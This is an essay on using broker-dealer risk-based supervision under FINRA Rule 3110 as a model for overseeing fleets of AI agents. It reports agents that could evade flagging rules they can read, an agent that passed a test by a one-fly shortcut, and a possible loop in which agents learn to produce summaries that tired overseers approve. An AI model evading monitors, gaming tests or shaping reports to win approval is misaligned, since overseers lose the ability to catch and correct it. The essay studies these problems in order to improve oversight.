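# Risk-based supervision of broker-dealers as a model for overseeing AI agents

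## How brokerage firms supervise their staff, and why the method is proposed for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with limited human input. It may answer customers, change records, write and run software, or pay bills. A company can run many agents in parallel (an agent fleet) under one person or team, making that person or team responsible for far more activity than anyone could read. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 agents each take 500 actions a day. At thirty seconds per action, reading all 50,000 would take about 417 hours. A reviewer reading for eight hours would get through 960, a little under 2%, so someone would have to choose which actions to review.

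A brokerage firm, or broker-dealer, trades securities for customers or for its own account. US regulators hold the firm responsible for supervising its staff, even though the staff can write more emails and place more trades than their managers could review one by one. The regulators therefore allow risk-based review, in which reviewers concentrate on the items most likely to contain serious violations and the firm must be able to defend how it chooses them. The proposal would apply the same method to AI agents. Their overseers cannot read everything, but they could review more than what has already gone visibly wrong.

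### The regulators and the structure of Rule 3110

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-governmental, not-for-profit body. FINRA (2026) describes its work as writing rules for member brokerage firms, examining the firms, enforcing the rules and registering the people who work there. FINRA cannot change its rules alone. For example, when it wanted to let firms inspect their offices remotely, it had to file the proposal with the SEC, which it did in April 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). FINRA regulates roughly 3,200 firms and more than 630,000 registered representatives, the formal name for brokers, according to Financial Planning's *FINRA moves to make remote inspections permanent for brokerages* (2026).

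An associated person is an employee or other individual who works for a broker-dealer and falls under its supervision. A registered principal is someone who has passed a qualifying exam and registered to supervise the firm's business. Principals are often line managers, and some also sell to their own customers.

FINRA's *Supervision* sets out three related rules. Rule 3110 requires firms to supervise their staff, Rule 3120 requires them to test their own procedures, and Rule 3130 requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm has processes for maintaining those procedures. Most of what people call the brokerage model is in Rule 3110.

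Paragraph (a) of FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires each firm to maintain a supervisory system that is "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. Under this legal test, which applies throughout the rule, the system must be suited to preventing and detecting violations but need not catch every one. The firm must designate a principal for each type of business it conducts and assign every registered person to a named supervisor. It must make reasonable efforts to ensure that supervisors are qualified by experience or training. It must also have each registered person attend a compliance meeting at least once a year. The firm keeps final responsibility for supervision, whoever carries it out.

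Paragraph (b) requires the firm to put its supervisory procedures in writing. These should name who performs each review and state what that person does, how often, and how they document it. The procedures must provide for a principal to review all the firm's securities transactions and record that review in writing. They must also provide for review of correspondence with outsiders and of internal communications. The requirement to review all transactions is less strict than it sounds, because the rule's supplementary text permits risk-based review. The firm must also capture and answer every written customer complaint.

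The same paragraph restricts who may supervise whom. Supervisors may not supervise their own activities, report to the people they supervise, or have their pay or continued employment depend on those people, except in cases such as a one-person firm. The firm must also guard against less direct conflicts of interest, such as a supervisor's reluctance to question a broker who brings in a lot of revenue.

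Paragraph (c) requires the firm to inspect its main supervisory offices, and any branch that supervises other locations, at least once a year, and other branches at least every three years. Smaller locations must be inspected on a regular schedule, and FINRA presumes the interval will also be no longer than three years. Red flags, meaning signs of possible misconduct that a reasonable supervisor would follow up, may require more frequent inspections. The inspector cannot work at the location or report to anyone there, with an exception for very small firms. The written report must cover the testing of certain high-risk activities, where they apply, including transfers of customers' money to third parties and changes to a customer's address.

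The main changes to the rule since 2020 concern these inspections. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-02* (2024) announced Rule 3110.19, which lets a firm treat some supervisors' homes as "residential supervisory locations" and inspect them every three years instead of every year. It also announced Rule 3110.18, which created a voluntary three-year pilot of remote inspections. FINRA's *Frequently Asked Questions about Remote Inspections Pilot Program* confirms that firms outside the pilot have had to inspect on site since July 1, 2024. In June 2026 FINRA's board approved proposals to make remote inspection permanent and to lengthen the presumed inspection cycle for the smallest locations. FINRA announced that it would file both proposals with the SEC, which must approve them.

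In the pilot, inspectors found at least one problem in more than 20% of remote inspections and more than 40% of on-site ones, Financial Planning reported from a FINRA conference. When they found any problems, they found between two and three by either method, and FINRA's economist Patricia Ledesma Liebana was reassured that remote inspection seemed to have no blind spots. The difference in how often they found problems is hard to interpret because firms chose which offices to inspect remotely, and they mostly chose private homes, where there may be less to find.

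Rule 3110 sets no numerical limit on how many people one principal may supervise, so it provides no ratio of agents to overseers. The closest thing to a limit is FINRA's presumption that a principal will be the on-site supervisor of only one main supervisory office. A firm that wants to assign one principal to two or more must consider, among other things, whether that person has the capacity and time to supervise each location. It must then document why it thinks the arrangement is reasonable, and FINRA may scrutinise the decision. An overseer of AI agents has no offices to visit, but the same questions about capacity and time apply to supervising a fleet of agents.

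### One email, from capture to record

Suppose a broker writes to a retired client that a bond fund "can't lose". To review the message, the firm must first have a copy. It must keep brokers' business correspondence for the period set by the SEC's record-keeping rule, and its records must show who prepared an outgoing message and who reviewed it.

The next step depends on how many people receive the email. According to Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Amendments To Rule 2210*, a written message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is correspondence, and one to more than 25 is a retail communication. A principal must approve a retail communication before its first use. Correspondence can go out unread if the firm trains its staff in its procedures, documents the training, and checks that they comply. (In July 2026 FINRA asked for comment on replacing most prior approval of retail communications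 with a risk-based standard, so selective review may soon apply to them as well.) The email to the client is correspondence, so it reaches her before any reviewer sees it.

Surveillance software then selects messages for review by comparing their text with a lexicon, a list of words and phrases that cause a message to be flagged. "Can't lose" is on the list, so the software produces an alert, an item for a person to examine. The firm may also sample messages at random, which would have given this email a small chance of review even if no phrase had matched. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014) permits lexicon tools if firms understand their limitations and consider what further review those limitations call for. The supervisor also remains responsible for any defect in the selection criteria that leaves the system short of a reasonable design, even if the firm bought the software from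 a vendor.

A principal then reads the email or delegates the reading to someone who need not be registered, but remains responsible for the result. The reader has to judge the phrase "can't lose" in context, because it could refer to a football team. Here it is a promise about an investment, and FINRA's content standards prohibit false, exaggerated and promissory claims. The principal might correct the statement with the client, warn the broker, and retrieve his other messages about the same fund. The record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date, and what the firm did about any significant problem. FINRA does not count merely opening a message as reviewing it.

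If the broker had written "you'll sleep well with this one", the lexicon would probably have missed it. The firm could still show compliance for that message if its surveillance system kept an electronic record of screening it. A firm's review figures can therefore include messages that no person has read, because these count as "reviewed" in the regulatory sense.

### One agent's action through the same steps

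An AI agent in a company's accounts department might receive an email that appears to come from a supplier and gives new bank details. The agent might then update the supplier's record and pay a $40,000 invoice to the new account.

For an AI agent, capture means keeping an action log that records the agent's instructions, the email it read, the commands it sent to other software, the results, and the times. A broker's email is already a finished document that the firm only has to keep, whereas the builders of an action log must decide what it records. If a company logged a payment but left out the email the agent read, it would have little to review.

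To select actions for review, the company could write a rule that flags any payment made within a few days of a change in bank details. FINRA's inspection requirements single out much the same events in the work of human staff, and FINRA also requires a documented means of confirming such changes with the customer. The company could add random sampling, or have a second AI system score each action for risk. It should keep the flagging rules away from the agent, much as FINRA lets brokerage firms show the details of their surveillance settings to supervisors only. An agent that can read the rules in its own files could avoid triggering them, as could a broker who has seen the list of terms used to flag messages.

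The human overseer examines the alert and calls the supplier on a number the company had before the email arrived. The supplier knows nothing about a new account. The overseer tries to recall the payment and records who reviewed what, when, and with what result. So far the procedure matches the one brokerages use, including the drawback that review began only after the act.

A warning to a broker reaches only that broker, but when an overseer corrects an AI agent by changing its instructions, permissions or underlying model, the change affects every agent that shares them. The original fault may have affected all of those agents too.

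The table sets the parts side by side. "Doubtful" marks a pair whose likeness is in dispute.

| In a brokerage firm | With AI agents | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | AI agent | Doubtful: many agents may be copies of one model |
| Email or other message | Action log | Fairly close, if the log is complete |
| Lexicon | Automated flag | Close |
| Registered principal | Human overseer | Doubtful: no examination, registration or settled limit on workload |
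| Disciplinary record | Error history | Doubtful: an update to the model may make the history out of date |

### Where opinion divides

Some hold that the existing duty is enough, because a firm must supervise an AI agent's work as it supervises any other work, and the "reasonably designed" standard is flexible enough to cover new technology. FINRA's June 2024 reminder to firms of their obligations when using generative AI is consistent with this view. Others accept selective human review only within limits, such as requiring a person's approval before certain actions or capping the number of agents per overseer. A third group would leave most of the reviewing to automated monitors and technical restrictions, and have people design and test them. It is unclear whether this third approach would comply with the ban on supervising oneself, because the rule was written for people and gives no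 guidance on whether a monitor built on the same model as the agent is independent of it.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. To judge selective review, people need to know how often it finds the violations that matter, and how well it works when alerts arrive faster than people can clear them or when someone has misconfigured the software. Brokers mostly make mistakes independently, but agents that share a model, instructions, data or messages may make correlated errors, which tend to occur together. It is unclear whether this makes a sample more or less informative. Brokerage firms also practise heightened supervision, which is closer review of people with a record of problems. This assumes that past conduct predicts future conduct, and it is an open question whether that holds for an agent after its model changes.

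A federal statute allows the SEC to act against firms and individuals who fail to supervise reasonably, so when reviewers miss a violation, the question is how good the system had to be. People also disagree about whether personal liability makes supervisors more attentive or mainly more careful about their paperwork. Someone also has to establish that the reviews work at all, for instance with seeded tests, which put a known violation into the review stream to see whether the reviewers catch it.

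## The view that the existing supervision duty is enough

FINRA holds that brokerage firms need no separate supervisory duty for AI because their existing duty already applies. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a Bloomberg conference that "the supervisory requirements and obligations of firms don't change because of AI," according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. On this view, when a firm's AI agent emails a customer or places a trade, the firm is doing business through a new tool and must supervise that business under Rule 3110. The firm doesn't first have to decide whether the agent counts as a supervised person, because the people who deploy it are supervised persons.

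### The case for a flexible duty

FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, meaning they apply the same way whatever tool a firm uses. A message promising that a bond fund cannot lose money breaks the content standards whether a broker or a language model wrote it, and the firm is responsible in both cases. The firm is also best placed to prevent such mistakes, because it chooses the agent, sets its permissions and can switch it off, while FINRA may not see the agent's work until the next examination.

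A reasonableness standard may also need fewer amendments as technology changes. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), for example, proposes to loosen the rule on communications with the public. Under the present rule, a principal must approve "static" social media content before use, but need not approve "interactive" content such as a real-time exchange. A single post can now contain text that only its writer can change and still invite comments and shares, so FINRA finds the distinction hard to apply and wants to remove it. FINRA also doubts that the distinction reflects risk, since an unqualified influencer can mislead people in either format. The general duty to run a reasonably designed system needs no amendment to cover both kinds of content. A rule written today that allowed, for example, twenty agents per overseer could become outdated in the same way, because the right number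 depends on what the agents do and how reliable they are.

The same example counts against the simplest form of the view, because a rule with technology-neutral wording can evidently still have an effect that is not neutral. The requirement that a principal approve each retail communication does not mention technology, but it works only if principals can read messages as fast as they arrive. FINRA now wants to drop the requirement, partly because AI can produce messages faster than principals can read them. A more defensible version of the view is that the general duty is enough once FINRA has removed the specific requirements that no longer fit.

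### What FINRA has told firms since 2024

FINRA said in Regulatory Notice 24-09, its June 2024 reminder about generative AI, that the rules are technologically neutral and that each firm needs a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. FINRA has since repeated both points.

FINRA became more specific in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. The report's chapter on generative AI, *GenAI*, suggests that firms test a model before relying on it, keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which version of the model they used and when, and have people check outputs regularly for errors and bias. It also suggests that a firm using generative AI as part of its supervisory system consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy.

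The chapter lists the risks of agents separately. An agent may act without a person's approval, or beyond the authority its user meant to give it. Its reasoning may take so many steps that nobody can trace how it reached an outcome. It may disclose or misuse sensitive data, or lack the industry knowledge a task requires. If its reward function (the measure of success that training pushes a model to maximise) is badly designed, it may pursue results that harm investors. Agents also share the weaknesses of generative AI, such as stating false information as fact.

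FINRA then offers four considerations for firms that are developing agents:

- how to monitor an agent's access to systems and its handling of data
- where to have a "human in the loop", meaning a person who oversees or approves what the agent does
- how to track the agent's actions and decisions
- how to set guardrails that limit what it can do

These are sensible headings for a supervisory plan, but the firm has to supply the content. The second is close to the main question about agent fleets, but FINRA doesn't suggest which actions should wait for a person or how many agents one person can oversee.

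*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later post by Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described six types of agent that firms had begun to explore. It drew on staff conversations with numerous firms. Conversational agents respond to people and carry out tasks for them across several systems. Software development agents write, test and fix code. Fraud detection agents analyse data and escalate suspicious cases, and surveillance agents monitor trading and alerts for signs of manipulation or insider trading. Process automation agents run business workflows within set parameters. Trade execution agents analyse markets, devise strategies and place trades.

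These agents vary widely for a group covered by a single legal standard. A coding agent may introduce a fault that nobody notices for months, whereas a trading agent can lose money within seconds, so a review schedule that suits one could be useless for the other. The fraud and surveillance agents do supervisory work themselves, so a firm may soon have some agents doing the reviewing and others being reviewed. Ruppert concedes that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. That is a substantial concession from inside FINRA, but he does not conclude that the rules should change.

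Only the rules and the securities laws bind firms here. FINRA introduces its four considerations with the words "may wish to consider", and Ruppert's post includes a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones. Ignoring every suggestion would not in itself break a rule, but a firm that did so might struggle to defend its supervisory system as reasonably designed if an agent then caused harm in one of the ways FINRA had described.

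### The proposal to relax approval before use

In Regulatory Notice 26-14, issued on July 9, 2026, FINRA gives its most detailed account so far of how it would apply risk-based supervision to AI-generated work. The notice covers only communications, so it would not govern an agent that pays invoices or changes records, but it directly addresses the case where software produces more than a person can approve.

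A principal must currently approve retail communications, with two main exceptions: interactive posts, and communications that neither make a recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. Firms may supervise these more flexibly, as they do correspondence.

FINRA gives two reasons why the requirement fits AI badly. A firm must know how widely a message will go, and whether it recommends or promotes anything, before it can tell which standard applies. With a chatbot, the firm may not know this in advance. If the chatbot gave the same written answer to 26 customers in a month, the answer could move from correspondence into the stricter retail category, even though no one had decided to publish anything. The speed and volume of AI-generated messages make it harder to classify them. FINRA also reports that commenters and others find it hard to reconcile mandatory approval by a principal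 with extensive use of AI to review or approve communications.

Under the proposal, each firm would write procedures that determine which categories of retail communication a principal must approve before use. The procedures would have to be reasonably designed to ensure that communications meet the content standards, which would not change. FINRA would add a list of eight factors for firms to consider:

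1. the nature and complexity of the product or service, and how familiar the firm or its staff are with it
2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including people paid to work on it and people who endorse it
3. whether it recommends an investment or promotes the firm's products or services
4. whether it promotes something offered by an affiliate or another third party
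5. whether it appears tailored to a specific audience or individual
6. whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons
7. the medium and method of distribution
8. any history of problems that the firm's own reviews or regulators' reviews have found with particular products, services or methods

A firm could still have a principal approve everything. A firm that chose not to would need much the same training, documentation, surveillance and follow-up as it already needs for correspondence sent without prior review. It would also have to keep evidence that it had carried out these procedures and show that evidence to FINRA on request. Retail research reports would still need a principal's approval before use.

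Suppose a firm uses a language model to write social media posts. It might let general explanations of retirement accounts go out at once and review a sample of them the next day. A post comparing the past returns of two leveraged funds would wait for a principal's approval, because the product is complex and the post contains performance data. If the next day's sample showed that the "general" posts had started recommending particular funds, the firm would have to correct those posts and probably move the whole category back to prior approval. This arrangement depends on the firm sorting posts correctly before anyone has read them.

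None of the eight factors covers whether AI produced a communication or how many similar ones went out with it. The list is not exhaustive, so a firm could add both. But the factors mostly describe the risk of a single message, while FINRA's own argument about AI is based on speed and volume. A slightly misleading sentence that is a small problem in one email becomes a large one when it goes out in 10,000.

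The second factor is also hard to apply, because a language model has no qualifications in the ordinary sense. FINRA suggests that firms instead consider the qualifications and experience of the people who supervise, validate or review the AI tool. This keeps people answerable for the tool, but it is a poor measure of how well the tool performs, since a well-qualified team may be responsible for an unreliable model.

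### What the economic assessment measures

FINRA expects the change to save principals' time and let firms concentrate on higher-risk material. Firms would pay to write new procedures and might then have continuing costs for training, documentation and surveillance. Small firms might find the transition harder, though FINRA thinks they could gain most once the system is running. It accepts that some communications may receive less oversight but does not expect "any material loss of investor protections", because the content standards would stay the same, firms would remain responsible, and firms that skipped prior review would need training and surveillance. However, FINRA does not estimate how many more misleading messages might reach customers, and keeping the same standards does not show that firms will detect breaches of them.

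The assessment does contain useful figures from communications that firms must file with FINRA. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 4,501 retail communications that firms filed before first use and found 24% noncompliant. They also reviewed 172,898 that firms filed after first use and found 10% noncompliant. Some violations were only technical, but staff commonly raised issues such as misleading language and inadequate risk disclosure.

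A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so most of the roughly 17,000 noncompliant communications in the second group had presumably passed the review that FINRA proposes to make optional. This gives FINRA's case some support, because it suggests that universal approval gives less protection than it seems to. But the figures leave out the violations that principals had already stopped, so they cannot show how many more would get through without prior approval. The natural comparison would be the violation rates for correspondence and institutional communications, which firms can already supervise without prior approval, although the audiences differ. FINRA gives no rate for either.

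The same data show that how risky a category looks depends on what it is compared with. FINRA also wants to let firms file certain fund advertisements containing rankings or comparisons after first use instead of before. It describes the risk as low partly because 13% of these filings were noncompliant, against 24% of everything filed before use. But firms in their first year of filing made 1,295 of the 4,501 filings in that larger group, and 69% of theirs were noncompliant. Excluding them lowers the group's rate to about 6%, less than half the rate for the advertisements. A company sorting AI agents' actions into high and low risk would also have to choose a comparison group, usually with much less data.

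FINRA acknowledges that if firms could file these advertisements after use, investors might act on false information before anyone corrected it. In 2025 its staff took an average of 15 business days to review material filed after first use, down from 38 in 2023. A system that generates messages continuously could still repeat a mistake many times in that period. A firm's own surveillance would have to work much faster than FINRA's review to make up for the loss of advance approval.

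### The comments

FINRA's questions to commenters show that it still has much to learn. It asks how firms use AI to generate, supervise, review or approve communications, how they currently supervise AI-generated messages, and what difficulties they face. It also asks what would protect investors under risk-based review, whether firms should consider other factors, and how to treat automatic factual messages such as account balances and margin notices. These are reasonable questions, but FINRA asked them when it already expected no material loss of investor protection.

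Several commenters supported the change. Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal, argued that retail communications vary in risk and that firms should direct their reviewers accordingly. The International Council for Derivative Trading also supported the proposal but commented only on preparers' qualifications. As it disclosed, it issues credentials and would benefit from a rule that gave them weight.

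Gupta (2026), who works on financial models and wrote in a personal capacity, supported the proposal on the condition that firms supervise the model as well as its messages. He regards reviewing one message out of 10,000 as theatre. He would have firms test a model before deployment for violations of the rule, such as misleading performance claims and missing risk disclosures, and then monitor its live output against set thresholds for escalation. People would review the messages that could have the most serious consequences, and sampling would cover the rest. The model's reviewers would be independent of the business using it and would document its known failures so that an examiner could assess the whole system. Gupta takes this approach from model risk management, which banking regulators already expect of banks whose models affect important decisions.

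A firm could do all of this as part of a "reasonably designed" system, but it could also claim to have such a system without doing so. Gupta himself warns that the new standard might merely let firms describe their existing practice as risk-based. The methods of model risk management would not transfer easily either. Mondaq's *AI Model Validation In Regulated Financial Firms* notes that conventional validation assumes the same input will give the same output, which the tester can compare with a known answer. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and often no single answer is correct. A firm can still measure how often a model makes a prohibited claim across many attempts, but it must then decide what rate is acceptable, and the general duty does not specify one.

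The most awkward question for this view came from Collins, another supporter, who asked whether a firm whose staff produce large amounts of video or AI-generated content must review every item to categorise its risk or may rely on a documented sampling method. If sampling is acceptable, he wanted to know how FINRA would judge whether the method is reasonably designed, and he asked for examination scenarios and practical examples. FINRA has long accepted selective review of email, but Collins, who works under that system, could not tell from the notice how much review would be enough.

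State regulators were less willing to loosen control. Corso (2026), in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications*, reported on September 14 that a coalition of them had urged FINRA to monitor firms' use of AI and social media more closely. NASAA (2025), the association of state and provincial securities regulators in North America, had earlier asked FINRA to keep its wider modernisation of the rules "narrow and targeted" and to put investor protection first. Their position does not require a new law for AI, but it shows that regulators who accept the same general duty can disagree about how much discretion it should leave to firms.

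Comments closed on September 11, 2026. The notice changed no rule, and any amendment would still need the SEC's approval, as Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review* points out. On October 15 the SEC approved a different amendment to Rule 2210, which lets firms show projected performance to suitable audiences, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*. That amendment does not affect prior approval by a principal.

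### Whether a principal can delegate to software

If people cannot read everything, firms will want AI to do some of the reading. Rule 3110.08 lets a principal delegate the review of messages to unregistered persons. The principal remains responsible for the review, must take reasonable steps to ensure that they do it properly, and should keep evidence of overall control.

The rule's wording makes it hard to treat software as a delegate. In securities law, "person" often includes companies as well as human beings, but a program is neither. Software is more naturally read as a tool within the principal's own system of review, like a lexicon. The rule also covers only the review of messages, so it would apply to an agent's payments or trades only by analogy.

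The label may matter less than it seems, because the principal remains responsible either way. FINRA also states that generative AI communication tools can be part of a reasonably designed supervisory system if the firm vets, tests and monitors them. Under its proposal, software could help sort retail communications by risk and screen them after use, but a qualified principal would still have to give any approval the firm's procedures required.

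Using a model instead of a human assistant changes the work the principal must do to stay in control. She can ask an assistant why he passed a message, reread a few of his decisions and retrain him. If he overlooks one misleading claim because he is tired, he may catch the next. A model that fails to recognise a type of claim may pass every example of it, and much faster than any assistant could. Rereading a few decisions might not reveal the gap, so she would need test results for the kinds of violation that matter. Without them, she would be responsible for reviews whose quality she had no good way to judge.

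Randich seems to recognise the difficulty. IT Brew reported that he told the Bloomberg audience it is easy to let a model "get away from you" and that firms need accountable people looking at the models and their results. He expects this to matter more as agents become more autonomous. The existing duty identifies who is accountable, but it does not ensure that the person has the time, skill and information the job requires.

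### What SEC examiners plan to check

The SEC's examiners are taking much the same approach as FINRA. According to the National Law Review, their fiscal 2027 priorities, published on October 23, 2026, include checking whether firms' use of AI complies with securities law and fits their existing compliance and supervisory frameworks. The SEC now calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, but the legal standards are the same. Examiners will also check that firms describe their AI accurately, that their controls match those descriptions, and that algorithms give advice consistent with investors' profiles or stated strategies. They will review how firms supervise their use of AI in fraud detection and assess risks from outside providers.

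This continues earlier policy, as the fiscal 2026 priorities already included whether firms had adequate procedures to monitor and supervise AI, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Releases Its 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025). The priorities create no duties of their own, and a disclaimer in the SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) states that the document, like all staff statements, has no legal force. They matter because they show firms what examiners are likely to ask for, and a firm that has not kept agent logs or test results may be unable to provide them. FINRA's next oversight report, due in December 2026 if FINRA keeps to last year's timetable, could add more detail on agents.

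### What the view has to show

The existing duty is enough only if a firm can tell before an incident whether its system is reasonable. In the earlier example, a company has 100 agents and one reviewer, who can read about 2% of their actions. "Reasonably designed" might permit this if the agents draft internal summaries and forbid it if they move customers' money, but there are many cases in between. The standard could adapt as quickly as its supporters claim if FINRA answers Collins's question with worked examples. If firms have to learn the answer from enforcement cases instead, it will adapt only after customers have been harmed, and probably years later.

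Defenders also need evidence that the responsible person can prevent harm as well as answer for it. FINRA is well placed to collect some, because its staff review about 59,000 mandatory filings a year. If firms recorded which filings AI had generated and whether a principal had read them first, FINRA could compare violation rates for AI-generated filings with and without that prior review. A small difference would support selective review, at least for communications, while a large one would suggest keeping some requirement for prior approval. Trades, payments and changes to records have no comparable filing programme, so firms would have to produce the evidence from their own logs and tests.

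The view is strongest for brokerage firms, which already have record-keeping duties, outside examiners and penalties to support a flexible standard. Many other companies that use AI agents have no equivalent of Rule 3110, so the proposal would require creating a supervisory duty for them and finding someone to enforce it.

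## The views that selective human review needs limits or replacement

Whereas FINRA starts from the firm's duty to supervise, researchers who study AI oversight tend to start by asking how much one reviewer can examine properly and whether that reviewer can still change anything. Some accept selective review under certain conditions, such as a cap on each reviewer's workload. Others doubt that human review of agents' work can be the main safeguard, though they generally want to strengthen human oversight rather than abolish it.

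Most of these authors write about AI agents in general, but two groups who study agents in finance discuss Rule 3110 directly. Applying the other authors' arguments to brokerage supervision goes beyond what they wrote.

### Selective review with a cap on workload

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call "oversight saturation" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which sets out a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department in August. Agents act faster than people can follow, so reviewers start to trust the outputs or approve them by reflex. This can continue for a long time before anything visibly goes wrong.

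Their main remedy is a maximum review load for each person, set separately for each risk level and time period. The organisation would track how long items wait for review, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they overrule the agents, and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeded the limit, the organisation would have to slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers.

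Reid and colleagues leave the number to each organisation, which could calculate it. In the earlier example, each of the 100 agents takes 500 actions a day. If automated rules cleared 95% of these, a person would have to review 25 per agent. At thirty seconds an item, one reviewer could cover 38 agents in an eight-hour day. If a proper check takes three minutes, the same reviewer could check only 160 items a day, enough to cover six agents. The company would then need 16 reviewers or would have to pause most of its agents.

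A company could also evade the cap by shortening the checks or classifying fewer actions as risky, which would lower the calculated workload. That is a good reason to measure what reviewers catch as well as how many actions they review. Pausing low-priority agents might do little to reduce reviewers' workload, because automated rules may already clear most of what those agents do.

Reid and colleagues would triage agents' actions. Automated rules would handle low-risk, reversible actions, and people would review those that are high-impact, irreversible, unfamiliar or directed outside the organisation, as well as those in which the system has low confidence. Reviewers would have the power to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and roll back actions that have not yet taken effect. The organisation would also reserve some decisions for people so that they stay practised.

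A brokerage firm could adopt all of this under Rule 3110, but the rule has no equivalent of the automatic slowdown. A firm whose principals fall behind on reviews may keep trading and sending messages, although the backlog could later count as evidence that its system was not reasonably designed.

Researchers, government bodies and AI developers who met in Singapore in May 2026 reached a similar position. They thought people could not approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. Instead, people would make decisions at set intervention points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Elsewhere, they could monitor the agents and step in when needed, review finished work in batches, or have AI systems help them. The organisation would relax its approval requirements as an agent proved reliable.

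For example, a company might approve every payment an agent makes until it has made 2,000 without an error, then let it make small payments alone. That record doesn't rule out an error rate that would matter at scale. An agent with a 0.15% chance of error on each payment, independent of the others, would still have about a 5% chance of making 2,000 in a row correctly. A fleet of such agents making 10,000 payments a day would make about 15 errors a day.

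### The argument that oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept that agents need human supervision while they run. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions to test in advance, and checking only the final output misses some errors. They object that current systems require a kind of supervision that people cannot sustain. The overseer must judge each request as an expert would, remember the agent's plan and follow a rapid stream of messages and commands, often while doing her own work.

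Overseeing an agent also erodes the skills needed to oversee it, because as the agent takes over more of the task, the overseer practises it less and loses track of what is happening. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for a system's rare failures as the system becomes more capable. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", applying her point to AI agents.

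Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval as a training signal. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce confident, simplified summaries, which leave later overseers with even less information. They present this loop as a possibility and have not observed it in a deployed system. A broker may similarly learn what compliance staff overlook, but the problem would be worse with AI agents because a software update could pass the habit to every agent that receives it.

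Their remedies keep people involved but use their attention more sparingly:

- The organisation specifies what an agent may do without approval and makes it stop for explicit verification before consequential steps.
- Reviewers see a completed unit of work as a batch instead of approving each command.
- In some cases they record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Overseers take breaks, work in shifts and regularly do the underlying task without AI.
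- Nobody oversees work whose approval benefits them, a condition that resembles Rule 3110's restrictions on supervisors' conflicts of interest.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a document for the user to judge, they argue, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise one step of a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because explanations help only if the reader has the attention to question them. Finally, they reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, because that idea relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

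Much of their evidence comes from other activities. For instance, they cite a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, but writing an essay is very different from checking an agent's payments. The argument is plausible, and decades of research on automation support it. It remains unclear how quickly a reviewer of agents loses skill and how much breaks or rotation would help.

### Right answers reached the wrong way

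Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that putting a person "in the loop" achieves little unless that person knows what the agent can and cannot do, sees enough of its work, has real control over it, and can intervene in time. In the systems they have observed, developers concentrate on intervention, for example by adding a pause button, and neglect the knowledge a person needs to decide when to press it.

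Their best example comes from a computational biology laboratory where researchers test AI agents. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used only one fly. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

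The same could happen with payments. An agent might pay the correct supplier without confirming a change of bank details, and a reviewer who sampled completed payments would find nothing wrong until one of those changes was fraudulent. Sampling outcomes can therefore miss an unsafe procedure that has not yet caused harm.

Reviewing the procedure takes much longer. Passi and Singh describe a case in which researchers asked a system of five agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, the log would take half an hour to read, so one person could review about 16 such logs in an eight-hour day.

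Passi and Singh worry that overseers will become "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. They want developers to make it easy to trace each part of an output to the steps behind it. They want the organisation using the agent to secure access to the logs and give overseers the time, training and authority to halt it. They reject relying on the reviewer when these conditions are missing. They believe human oversight will always be necessary, but accept that reviewing every action would remove much of an agent's value.

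The evidence for this critique is still limited. Samir Passi is an author of both papers, so their agreement is not independent support, and the laboratory cases come from benchmark tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the wider research as mostly controlled studies of artificial tasks or conceptual argument. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adds a small study of 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. If the same is true of principals, a complete record of who reviewed what and when would be weak evidence that the review was any good.

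### Machine review of every action

If people cannot keep up, another AI system could check each action before it happens. An opinion article from SiliconANGLE (2026) calls periodic and sampled review inadequate for systems that run continuously, and favours continuous automated monitoring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers data for a similar view. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask for permission before running most commands, and users approved 97% of the requests. In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default. The check blocks commands it classifies as dangerous, and the agent looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking a person.

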